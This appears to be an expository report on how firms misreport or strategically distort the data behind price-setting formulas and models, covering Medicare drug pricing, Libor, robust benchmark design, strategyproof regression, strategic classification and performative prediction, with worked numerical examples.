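# Strategic manipulation and poisoning of the data behind models that set tariffs, prices and contract terms

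## How reported data becomes a price, and who can distort it

Regulators, public health insurers and market operators set many prices by rule, applying a formula or a statistical model to data to produce a tariff, a payment rate or a contract term. Often the only people who hold the data are those who gain or lose by the result. A drug maker knows what its customers paid after discounts, and a power-network company knows what it spent on cables. The authority can demand these numbers, check some of them and punish lies, but it cannot produce them on its own.

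In this report, a governance model is any formula, statistical model or AI system whose output sets or strongly guides such a price, and a reporter is any firm or person whose data enters it. Some governance models are elaborate, but most of those with a long record of disputes are closer to an average.

### One report, from sale to payment

The simplest governance model is a weighted average of reports plus a fixed margin:

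P = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ + m

Each r is the price one reporter submits, the w's are weights that add up to one, and m is a margin that the authority adds to the weighted average. Suppose three makers sell the same drug. Maker A sold 600,000 units at 10 dollars, B sold 300,000 at 11 dollars and C sold 100,000 at 12 dollars. The authority weights by volume, so A's report has a weight of 0.6 and contributes 6 dollars to the average. B's report contributes 3.30 dollars and C's contributes 1.20, so the average is 10.50 dollars. With a margin of one dollar, the price is 11.50 dollars.

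Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people, bases payment for most drugs under its Part B, which patients usually receive in a doctor's office, on prices that drug makers report. The law defines a drug's average sales price as the maker's US sales in a quarter, after price concessions, divided by the units sold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Part B Drugs Overview*. Makers send the price and the volume to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Where several products share one billing code, CMS takes their volume-weighted average and sets the payment limit for most drugs at 106 percent of it, as CMS's *Part B Drug Payment Limits Overview* explains. The 6 percent margin is therefore larger in dollars when the reported price is higher.

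According to CMS's *Understanding Medicare Part B Drug Payment Limit File Fact Sheet*, drug makers report their January to March sales during April, and the resulting payment rate takes effect on July 1. A discount granted in January therefore does not affect the payment rate until summer. Medicare Part B and its enrollees spent 51 billion dollars on these drugs in 2023, according to HHS OIG, the inspector general's office of the US health department. Spending has grown by about 9 percent a year since 2009, and MedPAC (2024), the body that advises Congress on Medicare payment, names the change in average prices as the largest driver.

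### Weight and stake

Two quantities govern how tempting it is to bend a report. A reporter's weight is how far the model's output moves when that reporter's input moves by one unit. Its stake is what it gains when the output moves by one unit. If a reporter shifts its input by d, its gain before any penalty or cost is

gain = weight × stake × d

To simplify the example of the three makers, we can assume that each collects P on every unit it sells. If Maker A overstates its price by 50 cents, the average rises by 30 cents and A earns an extra 180,000 dollars. If C overstates its price by the same amount, the average rises by 5 cents and C earns an extra 5,000 dollars. A is six times C's size but gains thirty-six times as much, because a maker's volume determines both its weight in the average and the number of units on which it collects the higher price. This is why market power matters so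 much for reported data. If A and B merged, the new firm would also consider the extra revenue on B's sales from overstating A's price, which A on its own ignores.

An authority can still reasonably weight by volume, because an average that counted C and A equally would describe the market badly.

When a Medicare billing code covers a single product, its maker's report alone determines the average price, and each dollar added to the reported price raises the payment limit by $1.06. When a code covers several products, overstating the sales volume of one priced above the average raises the average, even if every reported price is accurate. The maker of an original biological drug also has a small influence on what clinics earn from using a biosimilar, a near-copy of that drug, because CMS pays the biosimilar's own average price plus 6 percent, or 8 percent for some products, of the original's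 average price.

A reporter's stake in a price is harder to determine than the weight its data carries. Medicare pays the clinic that buys and administers the drug, so the maker gains only indirectly, if a higher payment leads clinics to prefer its product. MedPAC lists an inflation rebate among the changes made by the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, and a maker that owes money back when its price rises faster than inflation has a reason to keep the reported figure down instead. A stake can also be much larger than the reporter's own sales, as with banks that submitted rates to Libor, an interest-rate benchmark, while holding contracts whose payouts depended on it.

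### Four ways to move the number

A reporter with weight and stake has several routes to the same result. These examples are invented, to keep the mechanics apart:

- False report, an input that misstates a fact: a drug maker leaves a rebate out of the average price it sends in.
- Real-action manipulation, a change in actual behaviour made to move the output: the maker holds back a large discounted order from late March to April, so that the first-quarter average stays high.
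- Selective reporting, true data that the reporter has picked for its effect: a gas trader, free to choose which deals it sends to a price index (a published reference price that contracts use), sends only the expensive ones.
- Lobbying over the model's variables: the maker persuades the authority to leave discounted hospital sales out of the formula.

Only the omitted rebate makes the report false. An input audit, which checks the data against records or independent measurements, can in principle find it because an invoice somewhere contradicts the report. The delayed order would pass the same audit, since the sale happened on the date in the books. Delaying orders is still limited by the fact that the discount counts in the next quarter's average and by the need for a customer who agrees to wait.

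Whether a selective report is false depends on what the rule requires. Medicare's average covers sales to all purchasers, so a drug maker that left out its low-priced sales would be misreporting. A voluntary price index has no such requirement. Lobbying changes the formula's weights rather than the data, and the change affects every reporter in every later quarter. It is usually legal and sometimes justified, since a firm may have a fair complaint that a formula ignores a cost the firm cannot avoid. Whether such a complaint is fair matters especially in cost benchmarking, where a regulator compares electricity networks' costs to decide how much revenue each may collect, and the choice of comparison variables can decide which network looks efficient.

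### Training data and live inputs

The averages above use fixed formulas. When an authority instead estimates its model from past data, a reporter can interfere at two stages. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes them in its classification of attacks on machine learning. In data poisoning, an adversary inserts or modifies some of the examples from which a model learns. Other attacks alter the inputs the trained model receives when it makes a prediction, which amounts to decision-time manipulation.

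A regulator might fit a line relating network companies' costs to their customer numbers, then use it to set each company's allowed revenue. A large company that pads the costs used to fit the line tilts it for every company until the regulator refits it. A company that overstates its customer count after the fitting changes only its own allowed revenue. In practice, the same annual return may be used as this year's input and next year's training data.

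The literature does not use the term "poisoning" consistently. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Autoregressive Models*, studied a market actor who wants to move a forecast toward values that suit her. The forecaster uses a fixed, known linear model that predicts each value from earlier ones and feeds each prediction back in to get the next. The attacker has limited influence over the starting values. If the model multiplies the last price by 0.9, a one-dollar push on that price raises the next three forecasts by 90, 81 and 73 cents. Their method for computing the best push outperformed random and greedy attacks on synthetic and real series. The model never learns from the tampered values, so despite the paper's title this is decision-time manipulation. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, extends the term differently, to include tampering with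 ready-made models and with reference sources that systems consult. For prices, NIST's narrower sense is more useful because it separates damage that outlasts a decision from damage that ends with it.

### Attackers and reporters

Security research usually starts from an attacker who could have any goal and must find a way to reach the data. NIST classifies attackers by their goal (disrupting the service, distorting its predictions or extracting private information), by what they control, and by what they know. Economists start from a strategic reporter, who has a clear goal and legitimate access to the data. The maker in the Medicare example has this access because the law requires it to send data every quarter.

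The difference affects how an authority should defend itself. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained against the wrong opponent. Its experiments used image classifiers, which are very different from tariff models, but the same reasoning applies. Standard adversarial training prepares a model for an opponent who gains from any error. On a common set of small photographs, a model trained this way got 79.8 percent right when nobody attacked, compared with 93.1 percent for a model with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 45.5 percent against an opponent who gained from any error, and averaged 69.9 percent against opponents who wanted one particular wrong answer for each kind of image. Preparing for every possible motive therefore reduced accuracy on clean data by 13 points, and a defender who knew the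 opponent's motive could hope to recover some of that.

An authority often knows the motive, since sellers usually want to look expensive or high in quality. But Ehrenberg and colleagues also found a risk in guessing the motive wrong. This could happen with drug prices, because the inflation rebate can give a maker reason to understate its figure, and an auditor who looked only for inflated reports would miss that.

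The authority cannot shut a reporter out as a bank shuts out a hacker, because without the report there is no price. But it knows the reporter's name and address, and it can fine the firm. Security research is also moving closer to describing attackers who, like these reporters, don't have to break in. Hershkovitz counts corporate competitors and insiders among the plausible poisoners, and points out that a successful operation need not breach any protected system.

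### Why yesterday's data misleads

Random errors in reported data tend to cancel as data accumulates, but strategic errors do not, because the pricing rule itself produces them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers a model in which a seller's algorithm sets each customer's price from features the customer reports, and customers who know the pricing rule misstate those features to get a lower price. An algorithm that takes the reports at face value keeps charging too little. Its losses, measured against a seller who knows every customer's best price, grow at least in proportion to the number of sales. The remedy in that model is to post random prices for a while, since customers have no reason to misstate their features when the price does not depend on them.

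Economists described this problem long before machine learning researchers took it up. Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart and his 1975 article on British monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. For example, a survey of drug prices that tracked the market when no payments depended on it may track the market badly once it is used to set payments.

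In what became known as the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people adapt their behaviour to the policy they face, so relationships estimated under one policy change when the policy does. An authority that tests a new formula on old reports therefore learns what the formula would have paid if nobody had responded to it.

Machine-learning researchers now study the wider problem as performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it later receives. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) treats that problem as central to the Lucas critique. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats borrowers who rearrange their finances to get a better score from a credit model as a case of Goodhart's law, but disputes that the field merely repackages that law. The field aims to find models that work well on the data their own use brings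 about.

### What each kind of evidence can bear

Theorists can prove that a reporter with a given weight and stake would gain by lying, or that a rule is strategyproof, meaning that no reporter can gain by misreporting, but each proof holds only for the model it assumes. Much of the relevant work is in strategic classification, the study of prediction rules whose subjects change their data in response to the rule. Ehrenberg and colleagues note that most of this work concerns linear classifiers. How far its results apply to pricing systems of another form is an open question in each case.

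Simulations let researchers watch firms adapt over many rounds. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), simulated firms choose among seven strategies, from over-compliance to open violation, and learn by trial and error which are profitable, while a regulator adjusts its rules. The paper states that the costs and harms are design parameters, not drawn from a real sector. The simulation also assumes that firms copy profitable strategies more readily when a rule is easier to compute, so the spread of gaming within it cannot confirm that assumption. Such work can show that a mechanism is internally consistent and where its tipping points might be, but it cannot show how often real firms behave this way.

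Laboratory attacks on trained models show what is technically possible for an attacker with a given level of access. They are often criticized for assuming that the attacker has too much knowledge or control. NIST says that attacks with full knowledge of the system rest on very strong assumptions and are mainly useful for testing the worst case. Assuming that the attacker knows the formula is more realistic for governance models, because authorities often publish theirs. But a reporter rarely sees its rivals' data, and few reporters control as many records as a laboratory attacker might.

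Experiments with people test whether participants manipulate data when they have an incentive to, and random assignment helps identify what caused any change in their behaviour. However, the sums are usually small, and participants don't answer to a compliance department or risk losing a licence.

Statistical studies of working systems cover real firms with real money at stake, and can estimate the size of a distortion across a whole market, but their results can be hard to interpret. Reports that cluster just above a payment threshold are consistent with manipulation, but may also reflect an honest change in practice that the threshold encouraged. Enforcement cases can settle that question because investigators obtain messages and ledgers that show who altered what, and why. However, these cases include only reporters who were caught, so they can't be used to estimate how common manipulation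 is among the rest.

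## Theory of misreporting to a fixed formula

Once lying has a cost, a reporter's weight and stake determine how far it will go. Consider a buyer, who wants the formula price to be low. It pays that price on Q units under long-term contracts, and the price it reports from its open-market purchases enters the formula with weight w. If it understates its report by m dollars, the formula price falls by wm and the buyer saves wQm. A small gap between report and invoice can pass for a clerical error, but a large one needs false paperwork and a story for the auditor, so let the cost of lying rise with the square of the gap, as (c/2)m². The buyer's profit is then

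wQm − (c/2)m²

The buyer should keep shading its report until one more cent costs as much as it saves, which happens where cm = wQ. That gives

best m = wQ/c

price change = w × m = w²Q/c

A report with more weight in the formula moves the price further for each dollar of understatement, so its sender also chooses a larger understatement.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Q is 1,000,000 units and c is 200,000. A buyer with a weight of 0.6 understates its price by 3 dollars, which lowers the formula price by 1.80 dollars. This saves the buyer 1.8 million dollars at a cost of 900,000 dollars. A buyer with a weight of 0.1 and the same contracts understates its price by 50 cents, which lowers the formula price by 5 cents. Ten such buyers acting separately would together lower it by 50 cents, so splitting a market among many reporters reduces the distortion but does not remove it.

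Every buyer lies in this example, because with a squared cost a very small lie costs almost nothing. If the cost were instead proportional to the size of the lie, a buyer would tell the truth when wQ was below the cost per dollar of lying and lie as much as it could when wQ was above it.

### Mean, trimmed mean and median

An obvious response is to replace the average with a formula that ignores extreme reports. Suppose five buyers with equal weight truly paid 9, 10, 10.50, 11 and 13 dollars. Their mean is 10.70 dollars. The median, the middle report, is 10.50, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. If the buyer who paid 13 dollars reports zero, the mean falls to 8.10 dollars, the trimmed mean to 9.83 and the median to 10. An even lower report would lower the mean further but would not change the trimmed mean or the median. The buyer who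 paid 9 dollars cannot lower the median, because its report is already below the median.

This protection depends on the other reports. With unequal weights, the median is the report at which the running total of weights, counted from the lowest price upwards, reaches one half. If one reporter has more than half the weight, its report is always the median.

In this example, buyers A, B and C have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and actually paid 10, 11 and 12 dollars. Each buys a million units at the formula price, and c is still 200,000. If B and C report honestly, A does best as follows.

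| Formula | Effective weight of A's report | A's best understatement | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.6 | $3.00 | $1.80 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping the top and bottom quarter of the weight | 0.7 | $3.50 | $2.45 |
| Weighted median | 1.0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |

Trimming prevents manipulation by C, which could lower the weighted mean by 5 cents but cannot gain by misreporting under either of the other formulas. It backfires against A, because dropping a quarter of the weight at each end removes all of C's report and half of B's, which raises A's share of what remains. The usual guarantee in robust statistics is that the median tolerates bad data that makes up less than half of the total, but a dominant firm can exceed that limit on its own. A firm is already in this position when its product is the only one under a Medicare billing code. Counting every firm equally would reduce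 A's weight to one third, but A could then regain weight by reporting through several subsidiaries.

The best formula also depends on what makes manipulation expensive. *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) models a single manipulator who can alter any price in a sample. The manipulator pays a fixed cost for each price altered, plus a cost that rises ever more steeply with the size of the change. The best formula makes it as expensive as possible to push the result to a given level.

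Suppose a manipulator wants to raise the mean or median of 100 identical prices by one dollar. If the cost of manipulation depends only on the size of the changes, the cheapest way to raise the mean is to add a dollar to all 100 prices, while adding a dollar to 51 of them is enough to raise the median, so the mean is safer. If the cost depends only on the number of changes, adding 100 dollars to a single price raises the mean, but the median still takes 51 changes. When both size and number affect the cost, and the honestly reported prices would all be the same, the best choice is a trimmed mean, with more trimming as the fixed cost per change grows.

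Hernando-Veciana uses this result to explain why Euribor and the 4 p.m. currency fix use means, while several services that supply prices to blockchain contracts use medians. On a blockchain, each trade carries a fee that does not depend on its size, and special short-term loans can make a larger trade cost almost nothing extra.

A regulated firm that files one return a year doesn't closely resemble this manipulator, because it can alter only its own figure. The finding about weights may be more useful to a regulator. When the cost of manipulation depends on the size of the distortion, the best weights are proportional to the marginal cost of distorting each price. An authority that followed this rule would give the most weight to the data that is hardest to fake, which need not come from the largest firm.

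### Weights for trades of different sizes

Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, asked how much weight the administrator of a financial benchmark should give to small and large trades. In their model, n traders make one trade each. The administrator sees only prices and sizes, and multiplies each price by a weight f(s) that depends on the trade's size s. Each trader has a private exposure R to the benchmark. A trader can manipulate the benchmark by making a trade of any size at a price that is off by z. It then loses γsz by buying too high or selling too low, where γ scales the loss.

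Manipulation brings in R × f(s) × z and costs γ × s × z. The z cancels, so a trader manipulates whenever Rf(s) is greater than γs for some trade size. To keep everyone honest, the administrator has to hold f(s) at or below γs/R̄ for every size, where R̄ is the largest possible exposure. The weights must also add up to one on average. Both conditions can hold only if

R̄ ≤ n × γ × (average trade size)

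Honest reporting is therefore possible when many large trades feed the benchmark and nobody has too large a stake in its value. Libor met neither condition. Duffie and Dworczak cite an estimate of 200 trillion dollars in contracts linked to it, while on some days in 2012 banks made no one-month or six-month dollar loans to one another.

Even where full honesty is possible, it may not be the best aim. Duffie and Dworczak give an example with ten traders in which the largest exposure is exactly at the limit. Only weights strictly proportional to trade size keep everyone honest, and they give the benchmark a mean squared error (its average squared distance from the true value) of 0.167. A rule that stops raising the weight beyond a certain trade size lets a fifth of the traders manipulate, but lowers the error to about 0.160. If nobody manipulated, equal weights would average out the noise best,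 because in this model a small trade is as informative as a large one, so proportional weights waste much of the information in small trades.

The best rule gives almost no weight to very small trades, since a trader loses little by making one at a bad price. The weight then rises with size and levels off. If it kept rising, the traders with the most to gain would make very large trades and dominate the result.

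A trader can defeat such a rule by splitting one large order into several smaller ones that together get more weight. If the administrator cannot detect or prevent this, Duffie and Dworczak show that the best linear rule is the ordinary volume-weighted average price. It also reduces manipulation to the lowest level that any unbiased rule in their model can reach, but it is less accurate. In an example where exposures have no upper limit, 7 percent of traders manipulate the volume-weighted average and its error is 0.19. Under the best rule when orders cannot be split, 28 percent manipulate and the error is 0.142. A simple compromise, with weights proportional to size up to a cap, comes close to that rule, with 24 percent manipulating and an error of 0.149.

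These results don't transfer easily to a drug price or a network tariff. In the model, traders are equally likely to want the benchmark higher or lower, so their manipulations cancel on average and leave only noise. When every reporter is a seller, the errors all go in the same direction and bias the price. The traders in the model also differ only by chance, which excludes a permanently dominant firm. The analysis excludes the median as well, because each weight depends on the size of a trade but not on its price. Duffie and Dworczak leave open how accurate a median would be once traders respond to it.

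### A mechanism for Libor

*A Mechanism for LIBOR* (Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman, 2017) lets the administrator impose fines, which Duffie and Dworczak rule out. Libor was a trimmed mean. The administrator dropped the top and bottom quarter of the rates that a panel of banks submitted and averaged the rest. The proposal replaces these submissions with the rates on the banks' actual loans. Since a bank can still deliberately borrow at an odd rate, the administrator also needs a second opinion on what the rate should have been.

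After setting Libor for the day, the administrator asks the other banks for the lowest rate at which each would lend to a given bank. The administrator draws a threshold rate at random and picks one of the banks that stated a rate at or below it. That bank must lend at the threshold rate. The loan is synthetic, in that the money goes to the administrator, who repays it only if the borrowing bank would have repaid a similar loan.

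Suppose the lowest rate a bank would accept on a loan is 3 percent. If it states 3.2 and the threshold is 3.1, it misses a profitable loan. If it states 2.8 and the threshold is 2.9, it may have to lend at a loss. Its statement affects whether it lends but not the rate it receives, so it does best by telling the truth. Regulators who offer firms a menu of contracts rely on a similar idea, since a choice that affects a firm's profit reveals more than a statement with no financial consequences.

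The administrator then fines each bank in proportion to the square of the gap between its loan rates and a comparison rate. It builds that comparison rate from the answers and, in some cases, the loans of the other banks, so no bank can influence its own yardstick. With n banks making T loans each, an average exposure of R̂ and a cost coefficient of δ, manipulation moves Libor by

R̂ / (nT(δ + a))

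where a is the size of the fine. If a is zero, this is the buyer's w²Q/c in other letters, summed over the banks. A fine simply adds to the cost of lying. If the buyer with a weight of 0.6 faced a fine as steep as its existing cost, and the comparison rate were right on average, it would understate by 1.50 dollars instead of 3 and move the price by 90 cents. No finite fine brings the distortion to zero, so Coulter and colleagues conclude that the administrator should set the fine as high as the law allows.

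They also find that adding banks improves Libor's accuracy more than adding loans per bank. For the same total number of loans, doubling the number of banks halves the part of Libor's error variance that comes from manipulation, because the banks' separate exposures offset one another.

The mechanism depends on reporters knowing about each other's business. Coulter and colleagues assume that every bank knows the market rates of all the others, but concede that in reality a bank may know only some of them. The assumption is plausible for banks that lend to one another every day. It is much less plausible for drug makers, who rarely know what discounts their rivals give, or for network companies, which have no standing offers to build their neighbours' substations.

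### Fitting a line to reports

Some authorities fit a line to the reports instead of averaging them, as in the earlier example of network companies' costs and customer numbers. The standard method, least squares, chooses the line that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the data. Using absolute loss instead minimizes the sum of the sizes of the gaps, without squaring them. When there is nothing to predict from, the line reduces to a single number, which is the mean under least squares and the median under absolute loss.

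Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, proved that fitting with absolute loss is strategyproof when each reporter has one data point and wants the fitted value there to be as close as possible to its true value. One of their examples is the fashion chain Zara, which forecasts demand partly from its store managers' requests. A manager who wants enough coats to sell, but none left unsold, meets this condition.

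Suppose three managers need 10, 11 and 15 coats, and every store must receive the same number. If all three report honestly, least squares gives the mean, 12. The third manager can raise it to the 15 she wants by asking for 24. Absolute loss gives the median, which is 11 whether she asks for 15 or 24. She can change it only by asking for fewer than 11, which moves the result further from what she needs. The same holds for a sloping line. Exaggeration works under least squares because a point's pull on the line grows with its distance from the line, but it gains nothing under absolute loss, where the pull is the same at any distance.

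The protection extends to groups. If some members of a coalition gain by lying together, at least one other member loses. Chen, Podimata and colleagues, in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018), showed that the protection still holds when reporters have different weights and when the method penalises complicated fits. The fitting method needs a fixed rule for choosing between lines that fit equally well, and it loses some accuracy. Chen and colleagues proved that any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, produce at least twice the squared error of least squares, so a method whose error is always close to that of least squares must be open to manipulation.

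The condition about what reporters want is the one most likely to fail in pricing. A buyer wants the formula price to be low, not close to what it truly paid. In the example of five buyers, the one who paid 13 dollars cut the median by 50 cents with a false report, so the same formula is strategyproof for store managers but not for buyers. If regulated companies all want a high cost line, an absolute-loss line still gives some protection, because companies already above it gain nothing by padding their costs further. A company just below the line may still gain by reporting costs above it. The theorem also assumes that reporters can misstate only the quantity that the line predicts, so it doesn't cover a network company that overstates its customer count.

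A reporter that owns several points can also gain by lying. Suppose an authority sets one number for five districts by taking the median of the reported values. Company A runs three of the districts, with true values of 0, 0 and 10, and company B runs two, both with a true value of 10. If both report honestly, the median is 10 and A's total error across its districts is 20. If A reports 0 for its third district as well, the median drops to 0 and A's total error falls to 10, while B's rises from 0 to 20. The lie worsens the fit in one of A's districts but improves it in the other two. A owns most of the points in this example, but a reporter can gain from such a lie without owning a majority.

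Dekel and colleagues show that payments can largely fix this. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a standard scheme in economics, each reporter pays for the harm its report does to the others. If a unit of error is worth a dollar, lying would save company A 10 dollars and cost it 20. The result holds for any way of measuring error, and the possible gain from lying shrinks towards zero as the number of sampled points grows.

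Without payments, the researchers could find a roughly honest method only for some simple kinds of fit, and its total error can be up to three times the smallest possible. For richer models, they give strong evidence that no method is both roughly honest and roughly accurate.

### Stakes, collusion and side payments

An authority that knew a buyer's weight, stake and costs could compute the distortion and reverse it. In the illustration, it would add 1.80 dollars back to the price. Similarly, Coulter and colleagues argue that Libor's administrator could subtract the effect of the banks' average exposure if that average were known. But stakes are often private, and if the authority relied on the buyer to declare Q, the buyer could misreport that too. According to Coulter and colleagues, hidden stakes also prevent the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments from working for Libor, because each bank's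 exposure and borrowing costs are both private.

Dawkins, Han and Xu (2021), in *The Limits of Optimal Pricing in the Dark*, studied an extreme case in which a seller knows nothing about its only buyer except how that buyer responds to prices. The buyer picks a false set of preferences and acts on it consistently, so every purchase is genuine. If the seller's unit costs do not rise with output, the buyer's best pretence leaves the seller with essentially no profit, although it can be computationally very hard to find. More flexible pricing schemes don't necessarily help the seller, and in some examples they leave it worse off.

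Collusion undoes the benefit of having many small reporters. With the figures used above, six buyers with weights of 0.1 would lower the price by a total of 30 cents if each acted alone. If they agreed to maximise their joint profit, each would count the savings of all six and understate by 3 dollars instead of 50 cents. Together they would lower the price by 1.80 dollars, as much as the single buyer with a weight of 0.6. The median does not protect against this either, because the six hold most of the weight.

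Duffie and Dworczak assume that traders do not collude, but argue that their benchmark is robust to some forms of collusion because the weight on one trade does not depend on the others and traders gain nothing by comparing exposures. That argument doesn't cover an agreement in which each trader distorts its price to benefit the other as well as itself. The published version, Duffie and Dworczak (2021), adds a proof that only one linear formula is robust to "a certain form of collusion".

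Coulter and colleagues find that banks could still collude under their mechanism by making offsetting loans to each other at false rates. If the banks interacted on only one day, the pact would fail, because Libor is already set when the administrator asks for lending rates and each bank would act in its own interest. Banks that interact every day can punish a partner that breaks the pact, so the mechanism discourages collusion but does not prevent it.

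Side payments allow a party with a stake in the price to influence it through a firm that has none. Suppose a firm's report has a weight of 0.6 and the firm has no interest in the price, while a buyer of a million units submits no report. Understating by 3 dollars would cost the firm 900,000 dollars and save the buyer 1.8 million, leaving them 900,000 to share. An authority that collects data only from disinterested firms is therefore assuming that nobody will pay them to misreport.

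Duffie and Dworczak note that their cost of manipulation can represent such a payment. Two traders agree on a fictitious trade at a false price, and one secretly reimburses the other. The parameter γ is then the cost of moving each dollar illegally. In their ten-trader example, γ is 1 and honesty is possible for exposures of up to 5. If a secret transfer cost ten cents on the dollar, the limit would fall to 0.5.

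## Theory of models that learn from data their subjects control

A linear rule shows how far firms' responses can distort the data from which an authority learns. Suppose a public insurer pays hospitals α + βx per patient, in thousands of dollars, where x is a severity score that the hospital reports. A hospital that adds m points to its score gains βm. If the distortion costs it (c/2)m², as it did the buyer who understated its price, the same calculation gives

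best m = β/c

increase in payment = β × m = β²/c

This is the buyer's w²Q/c again, with the slope β as the weight and a stake of one.

If each point of true severity adds 2,000 dollars to the cost of treatment, an accurate rule has β = 2. A hospital with c = 4 then adds half a point to reported severity, which raises its payment by 1,000 dollars per patient and costs it 500 dollars. A hospital with c = 1 adds two points, which raises its payment by 4,000 dollars and costs it 2,000 dollars.

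Payment errors from uniform gaming are easy to correct. If every hospital has c = 4, the insurer can lower the intercept α by 1,000 dollars, and every payment is accurate again. But each hospital still wastes 500 dollars per patient on padding that only restores the payment it should have had, and a hospital that stopped padding would lose 1,000 dollars of that payment.

No single intercept can correct for hospitals' unequal ability to game. Suppose half the hospitals have c = 4 and half, perhaps chains with specialist coding staff, have c = 1. The average payment is then 2,500 dollars too high. Lowering the intercept by that amount underpays the first group by 1,500 dollars per patient and overpays the second by the same amount. It also leaves the ranking wrong. Before the correction, a hospital in the first group with a true severity of 3 collects 7,000 dollars above the intercept, while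 one in the second group with a true severity of 2 collects 8,000. After the correction, the second hospital is still paid 1,000 dollars more, although its true severity is lower.

A lower slope narrows the gap between the two groups, which grows with β², but it underpays hospitals with sicker patients. If true severity has a standard deviation of 2 points and is unrelated to c, the best compromise is a slope of about 1.67. This cuts the typical payment error (the square root of the average squared error) from 1,500 dollars to about 1,240. Researchers have tried corrections of this kind on people in Kenya.

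### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies rules that accept or reject, which in pricing are closer to an eligibility test than to a tariff. It models the problem as a game in which the designer first publishes a rule and the subject may then change its data at a cost. The designer wants decisions that are right for the original data, and the subject wants to be accepted at the lowest cost.

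Suppose an insurer wants to pay a supplement of 2,000 dollars to clinics with more than 60 rural patients. Any clinic can pad its list with people who will never attend, at a cost of 100 dollars a name. If the insurer publishes its intended threshold, clinics with as few as 42 real patients will pad their lists to qualify. If it instead requires at least 80 patients, a clinic with 61 will pay 1,900 dollars for 19 names, but a clinic with 60 won't bother, because the 20 names it needs would cost as much as the supplement. The supplement then goes to exactly the clinics the insurer intended, although those with fewer than 80 patients have to pad their lists to get it.

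Hardt and colleagues prove that a shifted threshold works whenever costs are "separable". Roughly, this means that each possible state of the data has a price, and a subject who moves to a more expensive state pays only the difference. A family with 50 books that wants to look like a family with 100 pays for 50 books. The designer can then rank subjects by how expensive their data would be to reach, and needs to find only one number, the cut-off, however many attributes the data contains. A sample of correctly labelled cases is used to find the cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes after gaming. Attributes that anyone can change for free do not affect the ranking. Hernando-Veciana's advice to put the most weight on the prices that are costliest to distort follows a similar logic.

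The resulting rule performs nearly as well as any published rule could, but it may still perform poorly if the informative attributes are also easy to fake.

For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues show that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. This holds even if the designer knows the right decision for every member of the population. The result concerns worst cases, and a regulator setting one threshold for thirty firms might have no trouble. The problem is also manageable when the cost function combines a few separable ones, but the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with their number.

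The researchers also tested the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The method classified reviews more accurately than a standard one even when the researchers had misjudged the spammers' costs and the spammers did only a little gaming.

### Refitting a model on data it has changed

Hardt's designer knows what gaming costs and anticipates it. An authority that does not know may simply refit its model each year. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, asked where this leads. They write D(θ) for the data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use, and judge the model by its average loss on that data:

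PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so that refitting on that data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk (PR).

In the hospital example, suppose the insurer starts with a slope of 2 and refits the line each year by least squares to reported severity and audited treatment costs. Padding raises reported severity without raising costs, and it does so by different amounts in different hospitals, so the fitted line is flatter. The first refit gives a slope of 1.75. Hospitals then pad less, and the second refit gives 1.80, after which the slope barely changes. The typical error at this stable slope is about 1,280 dollars, compared with about 1,240 at the optimal slope of 1.67. Refitting misses the optimal slope because it treats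 the padding in this year's data as fixed, when a lower slope would reduce it.

When predictions change the outcome itself, the optimal model can put more weight on a feature than the stable model does. A bank that rates a borrower as risky charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues model this kind of feedback as a coin whose bias depends partly on an observable feature, with strength μ, and partly on the forecast, with strength ε. Without feedback, the best slope is μ. With feedback, the stable slope is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal slope is μ/(1 − 2ε), so if both strengths are 0.2, the three slopes are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.33. The optimal slope is the steepest because more extreme forecasts push the coin further from fifty-fifty and make it easier to predict. A lender should be wary of this kind of optimum, since its model would gain accuracy partly by making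 risky borrowers more likely to default.

Repeated refitting reaches a stable model if the data respond weakly enough. The condition is

ε × L / γ < 1

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning that the data's distribution moves by at most ε when the model's parameters move by one unit. L limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the loss function's minimum curvature. Strong curvature helps because it keeps a small change in the data from moving the best model far. According to a 2023 review, also called *Performative Prediction*, each refit multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εL/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, five refits remove at least about 97 percent of the initial distance.

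If the condition fails, repeated refitting may never converge, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a case in which no stable model exists.

A model can stop changing under repeated refitting and still be a bad one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss and the data's response are well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem whose only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. When the data's sensitivity to the model is between half the limit for convergence and the full limit, repeated refitting converges to that model. So if a regulator's formula has stopped changing from year to year, that isn't evidence that the formula is right.

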